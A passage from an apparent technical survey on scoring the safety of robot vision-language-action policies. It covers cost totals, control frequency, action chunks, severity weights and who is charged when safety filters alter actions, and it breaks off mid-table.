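Lyu and colleagues deal with the mixture of safety and success by sorting rollouts into four groups: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. A rollout is unsafe if it contains at least one hard violation. They add three measures of what happened along the way. The first is cumulative cost,

CC = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ cₖ(sₜ)

where cₖ is the graded cost of hazard k and wₖ is its weight.

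A short, deep incursion can have the same cumulative cost as a long, shallow one. With the pan's 8 cm limit and 2 cm warning band, one step at 6 cm costs 4, the same total as four steps at 9 cm, which cost 1 each. Lyu and colleagues therefore also report risk exposure time, which is 1 step in the first case and 4 in the second. Their overall exposure time counts a step only once, even if the robot is near several hazards.

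The third measure is the safety-adjusted success rate. It gives each safe success partial credit according to its cost per step:

SASR(λ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(success and no hard violation) · exp(−λ · CCᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of rollouts, Tᵢ is the length of rollout i, and λ sets how quickly credit falls as cost rises. Failures and unsafe successes receive zero credit. With the proportional buffer cost and λ = 1, Policy B's cost of 30 over 200 steps gives it a credit of exp(−0.15), or about 0.86. Policy A receives zero because it came within 8 cm of the pan.

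The score depends on the units of the cost. If the evaluator measures Policy B's depth in millimetres instead of centimetres, its cost rises to 300 and its credit falls to 0.22. Lyu and colleagues use λ = 1 throughout, which has a definite meaning only once they specify the scale of the cost.

They tested four policies on their simulated tasks, with 50 rollouts for each combination of policy, task and setting. The earlier comparison of heat and ordering tasks did not include RDT or DP, which both generate actions with diffusion models.

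| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Normalised cost | SASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Every policy had more unsafe failures than unsafe successes, so checking only successful rollouts would miss most of the unsafe ones. The weaker policies' failures were no safer. Among OpenVLA-OFT's failures, 29% included a hard violation, compared with 54% of ACT's. The four policies rank in the same order by safe success, cost and SASR.

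The last two columns are hard to reconcile, however. ACT's SASR is 0.60 times its safe-success rate. To reduce credit that much, its safe successes must have had an average cost per step of at least 0.44, even allowing for rounding. Yet its normalised cost over all rollouts, including those with hard violations, is only 0.39. Unless its safe successes had unusually high costs, the two columns scale the cost differently. Publishing the raw costs and rollout lengths would let readers check which is true.

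Graded costs are more informative when conditions get worse. Lyu and colleagues tested five policies in ten of their scenarios, varying the layout, the instructions and the camera images. Changes to the layout reduced safety most, while ordinary rewording of the instructions had little effect. As the images deteriorated, cumulative cost rose before the rate of safe success collapsed. The policies were moving closer to hazards while still completing many tasks, and a count of safe successes alone would have shown this only later.

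The four-way split can also explain why two policies have the same safety rate. The results that Fan and colleagues report for RoboCasa-365 contain enough information to calculate it:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

About half of each policy's rollouts are safe (52.0% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and 50.1% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1). But more than half of GigaWorld's safe rollouts fail the task, while almost nine in ten of Xiaomi's complete it. Xiaomi's policy is therefore far more likely to complete the task safely, but it is also nearly twice as likely to complete it unsafely. A buyer who would discard every failed attempt might prefer Xiaomi's policy, while one worried about damage in any attempt would see little difference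 between the two.

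## Control frequency and action chunks

An episode cost counts control steps, but the length of a step varies between robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, note that Open X-Embodiment, a widely used training collection that covers 22 robots, mixes control frequencies. A cost of 40 can therefore mean two seconds of violation on one robot and less than one second on another. Many VLA policies also predict several actions at once, and the robot may carry out all of them before the policy receives a new camera image.

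### The same motion at two control rates

If the evaluator records the two cup-carrying rollouts at 50 Hz instead of 20 Hz, each step lasts 20 ms instead of 50 ms. The impact with the shelf then covers one to three steps, depending on how long the force stayed above 200 N.

| | Policy A, 20 Hz | Policy A, 50 Hz | Policy B, 20 Hz | Policy B, 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the pan's zone | 12 | about 30 | 40 | about 100 |
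| Steps above 200 N | 1 | 1–3 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode cost | 13 | about 31–33 | 40 | about 100 |
| Time in the zone | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 2 s | 2 s |

Policy A meets a budget of 25 at 20 Hz and exceeds it at 50 Hz, although the robot moves in exactly the same way. To correct this, the evaluator can multiply each step's cost by the step's duration Δt:

C = Σ cₜ Δt

The total is now in seconds, so a budget of 25 steps at 20 Hz becomes 1.25 seconds. At either rate, Policy A's time in the zone is within that budget and Policy B's exceeds it.

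The correction suits time spent in a zone, because the exposure lasts that long, but it does not suit impacts. If a 5 ms blow registers in a single step, it adds 0.05 seconds to the total at 20 Hz and 0.02 seconds at 50 Hz, and neither figure measures the blow's duration or force. Evaluators should count impacts as events and report the peak force. Policy A's record would then be 0.6 seconds in the zone and one impact of 260 N.

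Collision counts and contact time can also rank policies differently in published results. *SafeDojo* (2026), which introduces a method for training VLA policies to avoid collisions, reports both the share of episodes without a collision and the average number of steps in contact. On a task that required moving a bowl from a cabinet to a plate, the policy OpenVLA-OFT collided in 76% of episodes and averaged 21.7 contact steps per episode. With a safety filter called AEGIS, it collided in 34% of episodes but averaged 47.7 contact steps. Episodes with a collision therefore averaged about 29 contact steps without the filter and 140 with it.

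Other settings measured in steps also need adjusting when the control frequency changes. A discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a cost every 69 steps, which is 3.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.4 seconds at 50 Hz. Keeping the halving time at 3.4 seconds at 50 Hz requires a factor of 0.996. Fan and colleagues tested a rule that ignores force violations shorter than two steps, which is 100 ms at 20 Hz but only 40 ms at 50 Hz.

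### Converting a budget between episodes and steps

Safety Gym's budget of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of steps in its 1,000-step episodes, but on 12.5% of steps in a 200-step rollout. To keep the 2.5% limit, an evaluator has to lower the budget for the cup task to 5, which both policies exceed.

Some papers state the limit per step. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, train agents in Safety Gym with a limit of 0.025 on a task in which the robot drives to a goal. This looks a thousand times stricter than 25 but is the same limit, since their episodes last 1,000 steps, and their results do list the permitted cost as 25. Their formal constraint produces a third number. It requires the discounted cost to stay at or below

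d / (1 − γ) = 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5

The three numbers are consistent when violations are spread evenly over a long episode. If an agent instead commits all 25 violations in its first 25 steps, its undiscounted cost is still 25, but its discounted cost is about 22, almost nine times the limit of 2.5.

A per-step limit barely depends on the control rate. Policy A spends 6% of its steps in the zone at both 20 Hz and 50 Hz. But a percentage limit allows more time near the hazard in longer tasks. A limit of 2.5% permits 0.25 seconds in a ten-second task and 1.5 seconds in a one-minute task, although a hot pan is equally dangerous in both. A budget in seconds per attempt is easier to defend for hazards like this.

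### What happens between samples

At 20 Hz, a gripper moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm between samples. If less than 5 cm of its path lies inside a hazard zone, it can enter and leave between two samples at no cost. For a straight path with a length L inside the zone and a distance s between samples, the chance of missing the crossing is

1 − L/s, if L is less than s

The evaluator therefore misses a 3 cm crossing 40% of the time at 20 Hz. At 50 Hz the samples are 2 cm apart, so at least one always falls within the crossing.

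This matters little for large zones. A straight path can cross the pan's 10 cm zone undetected only if it reaches no more than about 3 mm inside the edge. But a zone that extends 2 cm from a candle flame is only 4 cm across, so the gripper can sometimes pass straight through the flame without incurring a cost.

An evaluator can catch most of these crossings by joining the recorded positions with straight lines and measuring the distance from the hazard to each line. Straight lines are less reliable where the arm turns sharply between samples. *VLPSA* (2026) uses similar interpolation to control a robot. It connects the positions in a policy's planned motion, and a safety filter follows the resulting path at a faster control rate.

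Interpolation cannot recover a brief force peak, because the readings on either side may be close to zero. Simulators usually compute physics in shorter steps than the controller uses, so the result depends on which readings the evaluator keeps. For example, if the physics step is 2 ms and the control step is 50 ms, an evaluator that keeps one reading per control step can miss a 260 N impact that lasts three physics steps.

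| What the evaluator logs | Recorded force | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the end of each control step | 260 N in 12% of cases, otherwise 0 N | 1 or 0 |
| Average force over each control step | 31 N | 0 |
| Highest force in each control step | 260 N | 1 |
| Force at every physics step | 260 N, three times | 3 |

Of these options, keeping the highest force in each control step is best for detecting impacts, although an impact that spans two steps should still count as one event. If the evaluator keeps only the last reading, raising the control rate to 50 Hz increases the chance of detecting this impact from 12% to 30%. A policy on a faster controller would then appear to hit things more often. This could affect a benchmark considerably, since a typical force violation on LIBERO lasts only one control step.

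### One decision for many steps

An action chunk is the short sequence of actions that a policy predicts from one observation. *PACE* (2026), a method for deciding how much of each chunk to use, distinguishes the prediction horizon, which is the number of actions in the chunk, from the execution horizon, which is the number the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation and predicts again. According to *SmolVLA* (2025), which introduces a small VLA policy, robots typically execute the whole chunk before the next prediction.

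Chunk lengths vary between policies and experiments. The version of OpenVLA-OFT in *SafeDojo* executes eight actions at a time, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz. *GaussVLA* (2026) predicts ten actions by default. In one test in *When to Switch* (2026), the policy π₀.₅ predicts 40 actions and executes the first 20, which would take one second at 20 Hz.

A policy cannot react to new events while it executes a chunk of actions. If a person reaches into the robot's path at a random moment, a policy that executes eight actions at 20 Hz receives its first image of the hand after 0.2 seconds on average and 0.4 seconds at most. In that time, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels up to 20 cm.

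So a single decision can lead to many violating steps, and an evaluator might object to assigning a cost to each of them. One alternative is to assign a cost of 1 to each chunk that contains a violation. Suppose the cup policies execute whole chunks from the start of the rollout and, as before, both enter the pan's zone at step 20 and Policy A hits the shelf at step 150.

| Actions per chunk | Cost per step, A | Cost per step, B | Cost per chunk, A | Cost per chunk, B |
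|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 40 | 13 | 40 |
| 8 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 | 13 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

With 40-action chunks, the two policies have the same cost. Their motion is the same in every row, so counting cost per chunk favors a policy that checks its surroundings less often. The number of actions executed per chunk can also change within a rollout. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) presents a method that shortens the execution horizon during physical interaction, such as grasping. A contact that spans several of these shorter chunks would have a higher cost than an equally long contact within a single chunk.

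Another option is to add up the step costs within a chunk and assign the total to the decision that produced it:

Cᵢ = Σ c(τᵢ + j), for j = 0 to hᵢ − 1

Here τᵢ is the step at which the policy makes decision i, and hᵢ is the number of actions the robot then executes. With eight-action chunks, three of Policy A's decisions have nonzero costs, of 4, 8 and 1. The episode cost is still 13, but an engineer can now see that the policy predicted the second of these chunks from an observation in which the gripper was already inside the zone. With 40-action chunks, all 12 steps near the pan come from a single decision made before the gripper entered the zone.

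Reinforcement learning for VLA policies already treats rewards this way. *BEE* (2026) sums the discounted rewards within a chunk and evaluates the chunk as one action. *StructRL* (2026) calculates a single advantage per chunk, which measures how much better the chunk turned out than expected. Training changes the policy's decisions, so it makes sense to assign both rewards and costs per decision during training. For a safety score, evaluators should still base costs on time and events, because the danger to someone standing nearby doesn't depend on how many decisions caused it.

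### Are longer chunks less safe?

Published comparisons of chunk lengths mostly measure task performance. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot carries out up to five tasks in a row, *GaussVLA* completed an average of 1.47 tasks with chunks of 10 actions, 1.65 with 20, and 1.32 with 50. In *When to Switch*, policies that predicted 40 actions and executed the first 20 did better than policies that predicted and executed only 20. According to the paper, this is probably because errors grow towards the end of a chunk, so discarding the second half removes the least accurate actions. Neither comparison counts safety violations, and a policy can complete more tasks while also hitting more objects.

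Changing the chunk length or execution horizon could plausibly increase or reduce violations. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that longer chunks mean fewer decisions but make each one harder to get right, because every action in the chunk has to stay within a narrow range of physically feasible motion. Shorter execution horizons let the policy respond sooner, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out that they also mean more transitions between separately generated chunks. If successive chunks would take the robot around different sides of the pan, frequent switching could itself cause a violation.

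Shortening the chunk also helps only if the policy uses the new observations to correct its errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests this by comparing how an initial error changes while a chunk plays out with how it changes when the policy predicts again. If the error grows during the chunk but shrinks when the policy predicts again, that is a direct reason to shorten the chunk. If it grows in both cases, a shorter chunk alone does not solve the problem.

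A direct test would be to run one policy from the same starting positions with several execution horizons and compare the seconds spent in hazard zones and the number of impacts. Fan and colleagues' software scores recorded rollouts, so the test would need new recordings but no new safety rules.

### Predicting the cost of a chunk

A policy proposes a chunk before the robot moves, so software can estimate the chunk's cost in advance. *CarryOn* (2026) uses geometry to predict where the gripper and any object it carries will be at each step, and releases only the actions before the first step at which either would come too close to an obstacle. If the fifth of eight actions would bring either too close, the robot executes only the first four.

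*SafeDojo* instead learns to predict the cost and uses the predictions during training. The policy trains in a video world model, a neural network that generates the camera images a sequence of actions would produce. A small additional network, the safety head, receives the proposed eight-action chunk and the world model's internal representation of the current scene. For each of the eight steps, it outputs the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle. It is trained on simulated rollouts, half with collisions and half without.

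The cost of an imagined rollout is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities:

c = (1/16) × (sum of the 16 highest contact probabilities)

A Lagrangian penalty applies a budget of 0.2 to the average of this cost over a group of rollouts. The formula ensures that a short collision still counts in a long, otherwise safe rollout, but it also makes the cost insensitive to the length of long contacts. If the safety head is certain of contact on some steps and certain of no contact on all others, three contact steps give a cost of 0.19, four give 0.25, and sixteen or more give 1. The contact time allowed by the budget also depends on the control rate, since four steps last 200 ms at 20 Hz and 80 ms at 50 Hz.

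On held-out data, the safety head scored between 91% and 97% on ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen contact step above a randomly chosen step without contact. This is good evidence that it recognises risky steps, but a budget of 0.2 also requires accurate probabilities, which ROC-AUC does not measure. In one experiment, the average predicted cost at the selected checkpoint was 0.101, well within the budget. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the policy meets the original cost constraint in deployment.

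The policies became safer in some tests. On the obstacle layouts used in training, they completed 53.3% of episodes without a collision, compared with 45.0% for policies trained with the SafeVLA method. On new layouts, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. In a separate test on one task, removing the safety head lowered the rate of safe success from 48% to 38%. The labels record whether contact occurred but not how hard it was.

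### Pauses while the model computes

A policy also needs time to compute each chunk. *FASTER* (2026) describes synchronous inference, in which the controller pauses until the new actions arrive. *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark for the effects of such delays, converts each delay into control steps. At 20 Hz, a 100 ms delay becomes two steps during which the robot holds its position.

Suppose both cup policies execute eight-action chunks and pause for two steps before each new one. The robot follows the same path as before, but Policy A now stops twice inside the pan's zone and Policy B stops five times. Policy A's episode cost rises from 13 to 17, and Policy B's from 40 to 50. On a real robot this increase is justified, because the cup spends the extra time near the pan. A simulator, however, advances only when the software calls for another step, so computing time doesn't increase the episode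 cost unless the evaluator adds it. Simulated costs can therefore understate how long a slow policy would stay near a hazard on a real robot.

*VLALagBench* extends each task's deadline by the number of idle steps, so a slow model can take as many actions as a fast one. This is a fair way to measure success, but pauses far from a hazard lower a slow policy's cost per step, just as deliberate waiting does. Reporting idle time separately would prevent this.

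Under asynchronous inference, the robot keeps executing its previous chunk while the model computes the next one. This removes the pauses, but *VLASH* (2025) points out that the model then plans from a position the robot has already left. With a delay of 100 ms, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s is 5 cm from its observed position when the new chunk starts. If that chunk consists of relative movements, a path meant to pass 9 cm from the pan could pass only 4 cm from it. The same policy can therefore incur a different cost on a slower computer, so evaluators should report the delay and the type of inference along with the control rate.

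## Severity weights for hazards measured in different units

Seconds near a hot pan and newtons against a shelf do not add up to anything by themselves. An evaluator who wants one cost per rollout has to decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. The severity weights in a cost function set this exchange rate. One can put the difficulty as an argument:

1. A single total for unlike harms needs an exchange rate between them.
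2. No physical unit supplies that rate.
3. So every such total contains a value judgement, and a total with equal weights contains one too.

In the kitchen example, let each step in the pan's zone cost 1 and the shelf impact cost w. Policy A's total is 12 + w and Policy B's is 40, so the two tie when w is 28. Safety Gym's convention sets w to 1, which makes A look safer. B looks safer if w is above 28. At 20 Hz, 28 steps last 1.4 seconds, so the choice depends on whether a 260 N blow to a shelf is worse than an extra 1.4 seconds within 10 cm of the pan.

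### Can an evaluator avoid the judgement?

If one policy does at least as well as another on every hazard, and better on some, it ranks as safer whatever positive weights are used. For example, in Fan and colleagues' RoboCasa-365 results, GR00T-N1.6 broke four of the benchmark's rules less often than WorldDreamer did and broke none more often.

But this is the only such pair among the 16 pairs of policies that started from the same scenes, although some of the others fail to qualify because of a difference of a single rollout in 900. π₀, for example, exceeded the limit on peak force more often than π₀.₅ (51.7% of rollouts against 33.7%) but less often tilted a carried object too far (8.0% against 19.4%). If an evaluator adds up the violation rates, leaving out the two furniture families because peak force already covers those contacts, π₀.₅ comes out safer unless a tilt counts for more than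 about 1.8 times as much as any other violation. Whether a tilt should count for that much depends on what the carried object contains.

Energy puts heat and impacts on one scale, but it does not measure harm. A 2 kg arm moving at 1 m/s carries 1 joule, while a 250 ml cup of hot water gives off about 42,000 joules as it cools by 40 °C. Letting the water cool is clearly not 42,000 times as bad as being hit by the arm. Replacement cost works better for crockery and cupboards, which have shop prices, but it is little help in weighing a burn.

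Two hazards are easier to compare on physical grounds when they threaten the same object. If a glass cracks at a certain force and also at a certain temperature, an evaluator can compare force and temperature by how close each comes to cracking it. The argument is therefore strongest for harms to different things, such as a person's hand and a shelf.

Giving every hazard the same numerical weight still involves a judgement about relative severity, because the effect of the weights depends on the units. In the earlier example, the pan's buffer cost is 25 for Policy A and 30 for Policy B, with depth measured in centimetres. If the evaluator also penalizes A for exceeding the force limit by 60 N, at a weight of 1 per newton, A's total is 85 and B looks safer. At a weight of 1 per kilonewton, A's total is 25.06 and A looks safer.

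Weights are still not arbitrary, because some are much easier to defend than others. An evaluator rarely needs an exact one. If the evaluator publishes the break-even weight of 28, people who would set w at 50 and people who would set it at 500 can see that they both prefer Policy B.

### Weighted sums

In ForesightSafety-VLA, Lyu and colleagues compute cumulative cost as a weighted sum but do not give the weights in the paper. Readers therefore cannot work out how many centimetres inside a heated zone count as much as a given excess of force, or recompute the totals with their own weights.

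OpenVLA-OFT had a lower average cost than ACT in all five groups of physical hazards, including force (0.17 against 0.40), spatial boundaries (0.22 against 0.47) and separation between the arms (0.16 against 0.34), so reweighting the groups could not reverse their order. RDT and DP are much closer overall, and the paper does not break down their costs by hazard, so different weights might put DP ahead of RDT.

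### The Violation Severity Index

Fan and colleagues try to remove the units instead. Their Violation Severity Index (VSI) gives each continuous rule a limit L and a "severe anchor" S, a value at which the violation counts as fully severe. If x is the worst value in the rollout, the score for a rule with an upper limit is

d = min( 1, max(0, x − L) / (S − L) )

With a limit of 200 N and an anchor of 400 N, Policy A's impact of 260 N scores 60/200 = 0.3. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, and any contact of 400 N or more scores 1. A rollout's score is its highest score on any applicable rule, and the index is the average score over all rollouts, with safe ones counting as zero.

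| Violation | Limit | Severe anchor | Value that scores 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N | 400 N | 260 N |
| Bystander object moved | 5 mm | 10 mm | 6.5 mm |
| Held object tilted | 15° | 30° | 19.5° |
| Object slips in the grasp | 2 cm | 5 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m | 113 N·m |
| Arm touches itself | Any contact | None | None (always scores 1) |

The last column sets an exchange rate between force and distance. Pushing a salt shaker 6.5 mm scores the same as hitting a shelf with 260 N, and pushing it a full centimetre scores more than a 390 N blow. Fan and colleagues write that an anchor marks where a violation clearly exceeds what its rule is meant to capture, "not an equal amount of harm across specifications". The factor of two for force comes from ISO/TS 15066, which allows higher forces in brief contacts with people than in sustained ones, and they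 call their use of it a heuristic. The index therefore doesn't show that equal scores mean equal harm, but because the anchors are published, critics can replace them.

Because the index keeps only the worst violation, an impact that breaks three overlapping force rules scores no more than one that breaks a single rule, and a displaced object does not add to the score at every remaining step. The drawback is that the index ignores duration. Suppose an evaluator adds a rule for the pan, with a limit of 10 cm and an anchor at contact. Policy A, which comes within 6 cm, scores 0.4 for the whole rollout. Policy B, which comes within 9 cm, scores 0.1, and would still score 0.1 if it stayed at that distance for ten minutes.

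### Where frequency and severity disagree

Fan and colleagues report that the policies with the fewest unsafe successes do not have the mildest violations. Of the 18 policies on LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B has the lowest rate of unsafe success but the third-worst severity index. Of the nine policies on RoboCasa-365, π₀ has the lowest rate and the worst index. The table compares each with the policy that has the best index on the same benchmark. Its last row gives the index divided by the share of unsafe rollouts.

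| | OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO | VLA-Adapter, LIBERO | π₀, RoboCasa-365 | π₀.₅, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69.4% | 97.6% | 32.4% | 42.3% |
| Unsafe successes | 10.8% | 17.0% | 12.3% | 19.8% |
| All unsafe rollouts | 22.6% | 18.0% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| Severity index | 0.174 | 0.104 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| Average score of an unsafe rollout | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Part of the disagreement comes from which rollouts each measure includes. The index covers every rollout, but the rate of unsafe success leaves out failures, so a policy can lower it by failing. OpenVLA-7B had slightly more unsafe failures than unsafe successes. Counting both puts it 13th of 18 on safety, which is much closer to its severity rank.

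Another part comes from the convention that contact between parts of the arm always scores 1, however light the touch, because it has no natural depth. OpenVLA-7B's arm touched itself in about 7% of rollouts, which accounts for 0.071 of the policy's index. Without this rule, the index would be between 0.103 and 0.174, depending on what else went wrong in those rollouts. The lower figure would put OpenVLA-7B among the best policies on LIBERO. The two policies with worse indices, π₀-FAST and SmolVLA, also had this kind of contact in about 8% of rollouts, while none of the other 15 had it in more than 3%.

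Tilt, by contrast, seems to have almost no effect on the index. When Fan and colleagues rescored the RoboCasa-365 rollouts with looser tilt limits, 2.9% of rollouts were unsafe at 20° but safe at 30°, so they broke no other rule and their worst tilt was between the two angles. Under the original 15° limit, the formula gives each of these rollouts a score of at least 0.33. Moving the limit to 30° should therefore have lowered the average index by about 0.01 or more, but it fell by only 0.001.

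The paper's definitions suggest a cause. The tilt rule applies only while the robot is carrying the object, and the formula that combines this yes/no condition with the tilt margin appears to keep the result from falling below −0.5. If the software measures tilt in degrees, even turning the cup upside down would score at most 0.5/15, or about 0.03. That would fit the published drop, although only the code can confirm this explanation.

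The near-zero weight on tilt affects the comparison that looks most like a real conflict between frequency and severity. On RoboCasa-365, GR00T-N1.5 had slightly more unsafe rollouts than π₀ but a lower index (0.268 against 0.318). It also tilted its load too far much more often than π₀, in 20.9% of rollouts, so scoring those tilts as the formula prescribes could erase its advantage on the index. The near-zero weight also favours π₀.₅, which has the best index on this benchmark and tilts its load almost as often as GR00T-N1.5.

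### One currency of damage

In *OopsieVerse*, Fan and colleagues use damage to objects as a common unit for hazards from force, heat and liquid. Each object has a health score from 0 to 100, and a task counts as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95.

This is the most physical of the shared scales, because a knock and a scorch both reduce the health of the same plate. The evaluator still has to choose how much health each event removes, and Fan and colleagues note that people set these parameters by hand for each object. The evaluator must also judge how damage to one object compares with damage to another, because under the 95-point rule a 6-point loss has the same consequence for a wooden spoon as for an heirloom vase.

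Damage also differs from exposure. If Policy B's two seconds near the pan don't heat anything enough to harm it, B causes no damage and gets a perfect score. That score is correct as a record of what broke. An evaluator who worries about what might have happened if someone had bumped the robot's arm needs a separate measure of time near the hazard.

### Separate budgets and strict priorities

An evaluator can also set a separate limit for each hazard instead of combining them, as a constrained Markov decision process allows. Suppose the limits for the cup task are 25 steps in the pan's zone and no impacts above 200 N. Policy A then fails because it exceeds the impact limit, and Policy B fails because it spends too many steps in the zone. If the zone limit is raised to 40 steps, B passes and A still fails.

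With a separate limit for each hazard, evaluators don't have to decide how many steps an impact is worth. They still have to choose the limits, but these are often easier to discuss because each concerns one hazard in its own unit. However, separate limits leave many policies unranked. With the 25-step limit, for example, both policies fail, and the result doesn't show which is worse.

Training can reintroduce an exchange rate between the hazards. A Lagrangian method with two budgets subtracts λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂ from the expected reward, where J₁ and J₂ are the expected costs and λ₁ and λ₂ are penalties that the algorithm adjusts. At any point in training, the algorithm trades one hazard against the other at the rate λ₁/λ₂. The budgets and the task determine this rate, so it may not match anyone's view of which harm is worse.

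A strict order of priority produces a ranking by comparing policies on the most serious hazard and using the next one only to break a tie. If impacts come first, Policy B ranks higher, with 0 impacts to Policy A's 1. If time near the pan comes first, Policy A ranks higher, with 12 steps to Policy B's 40. The exchange rate between the hazards is effectively infinite. With impacts first, no reduction in time near the pan can make up for one blow to a shelf. This is reasonable when the top hazard is injury to a person, but much less reasonable when it is a dent in a cupboard.

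Averages over many rollouts create a practical difficulty, because they almost never tie exactly. A policy with impacts in 2.0% of rollouts would lose to one with 1.9%, whatever the two did near the pan. The obvious remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but that can make the ranking go round in a circle. Take three invented policies and count impact rates within 1.5 percentage points of each other as equal:

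| | Rollouts with an impact | Average steps in the pan's zone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1% | 40 |
| Policy Q | 2% | 20 |
| Policy R | 3% | 10 |

Q beats P because their impact rates count as tied and Q spends less time near the pan. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because their impact rates differ by 2 points. Grouping impact rates into fixed bands, such as "below 2.5%" and "2.5% or more", prevents this cycle, although two policies on either side of a boundary may differ by very little.

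### A vision-language model as the judge

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, hand part of the assessment to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model looks at individual camera frames and scores several hazards from 0 to 1. The software multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. For Safety-CHORES, the household benchmark from the SafeVLA work, the weights are:

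| Hazard | Weight |
|---|---|
| Dangerous equipment | 5 |
| Critical points | 5 |
| Fragile collections | 4 |
| Corners | 3 |
| Blind spots | 2 |

The model scores how serious each hazard looks, but Tayal and Nambi set the weights between hazards themselves, based on their prior view of how much each hazard contributes to a real safety violation. The instructions to the model define "light contact with a mildly dangerous item" as 0.6 and being trapped in a corner with repeated collisions as 1.0. The weights for these hazards are 5 and 3, so both weighted scores are 3. Since the weights run from 1 to 5, one hazard at full score can count at most five times as much as another at full score, so an evaluator who thinks a kitchen knife falling is 28 times as bad as a bump in a corner cannot express that view.

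A simple statistical model then converts each weighted sum into a safety margin, using a yes/no label for whether anything unsafe happened in the episode. A second network learns from these margins to predict whether the robot can still stay safe. If the network predicts that the robot can, training rewards progress on the task. Otherwise, training pushes the policy back towards safety.

Tayal and Nambi report that this reduces cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA across five simulated environments. The costs in their results table give an average reduction of about 47%, ranging from 21% on household navigation to 74% on a reaching task with a Franka arm. Adding up the costs before comparing them gives 55%. The two methods differ because the sum gives more weight to environments with high costs, so it also applies an exchange rate, in this case between environments.

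The reduction is still substantial, and it does not depend on the judge evaluating its own output. In the environments where the paper defines the final cost, that cost is a count of steps or contacts that the simulator records. Because it is a count, the result is little evidence that the severity weights are right, since a policy could halve its violations while the remaining ones became more severe.

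The checks on the judge are weak. On a wheeled robot's camera images from just before contact, the best version scored 0.608 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance. On household navigation, it scored 0.548. The second figure may understate the judge's performance, because every frame of an unsafe episode has an "unsafe" label, including frames where nothing was wrong. But even a perfect score would show only that the judge can distinguish risky frames from safe ones. Testing its severity ratings would require people to rate the same events, and Tayal and Nambi report no such comparison.

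They did compare the graded scores with a plain collision signal, keeping the rest of the method the same:

| Environment | Success, graded | Success, collision only | Cost, graded | Cost, collision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 54% | 31% | 6.90 | 2.80 |
| Household navigation | 68% | 65% | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Household fetching | 49% | 60% | 5.50 | 7.14 |
| Franka reaching | 45% | 25% | 3.50 | 1.20 |

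The graded scores helped the policy succeed on three tasks, where success means reaching the goal without a violation. They did not make it consistently safer, since they more than doubled the cost in two environments and lowered it in the other two.

### Severity classes in system safety

Engineers who assess aircraft and weapons have faced the same problem for decades. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, rates the severity of a hazard's possible outcomes as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible. It separately assigns a probability level, from frequent to improbable. A table converts each combination of severity and probability into a risk level.

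The standard contains value judgements of its own. Its catastrophic category includes both a death and a financial loss of $10 million or more. The table also trades severity against frequency, since it rates both a marginal hazard that occurs frequently and a catastrophic one with a remote probability as "serious". But this trade is visible in the table, and it is limited because a negligible hazard never rises above a medium risk, however often it occurs. A weighted sum has no such limit, so enough minor violations, such as nudged salt shakers, eventually outweigh a death.

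Most importantly, the assessment records each hazard's severity and likelihood separately, while a scalar cost merges the two. Eckel and colleagues similarly object that expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. With a weight of 1,000 for an injury and 1 for a nudge, a policy that injures someone once in 10,000 rollouts has the same average cost, 0.1 per rollout, as a policy that nudges an object once in 10 rollouts.

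A household benchmark could not adopt the military categories unchanged. They class any loss below $100,000 as negligible if nobody misses a day of work, which would cover almost everything a robot could break in a kitchen. The benchmark would need finer classes, such as injury, breakage, and exposure without damage. Policy A's record would then contain one impact that may have damaged a shelf and 0.6 seconds of exposure to the pan, and Policy B's would contain 2 seconds of exposure. Readers who care mainly about the shelf and readers who care mainly about burns could both use these records, even though they would choose different policies.

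## Who is charged when a controller or safety filter changes the action

So far, the 260 N blow to the shelf has counted against Policy A. But the arm's controller can change the action the policy requested, and so can a safety filter, which alters or blocks commands it predicts will break a constraint. Either component can prevent a violation or cause one, so an evaluator has to decide which version of the action to score.

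### Three records of one step

An evaluator can record the action the policy requested, the command that remained after clipping or filtering, and the resulting motion. Suppose the controller accepts actions between −1 and 1 in each direction, where 1 means 0.2 m/s. The evaluator adds 1 for each broken rule. The rules forbid gripper speeds above 0.2 m/s, contact forces above 200 N, and moving a bystander object more than 5 mm. At step 150, Policy A outputs 1.4 towards the shelf.

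| Record | Content | Rules broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested action | 0.28 m/s towards the shelf | Speed | 1 |
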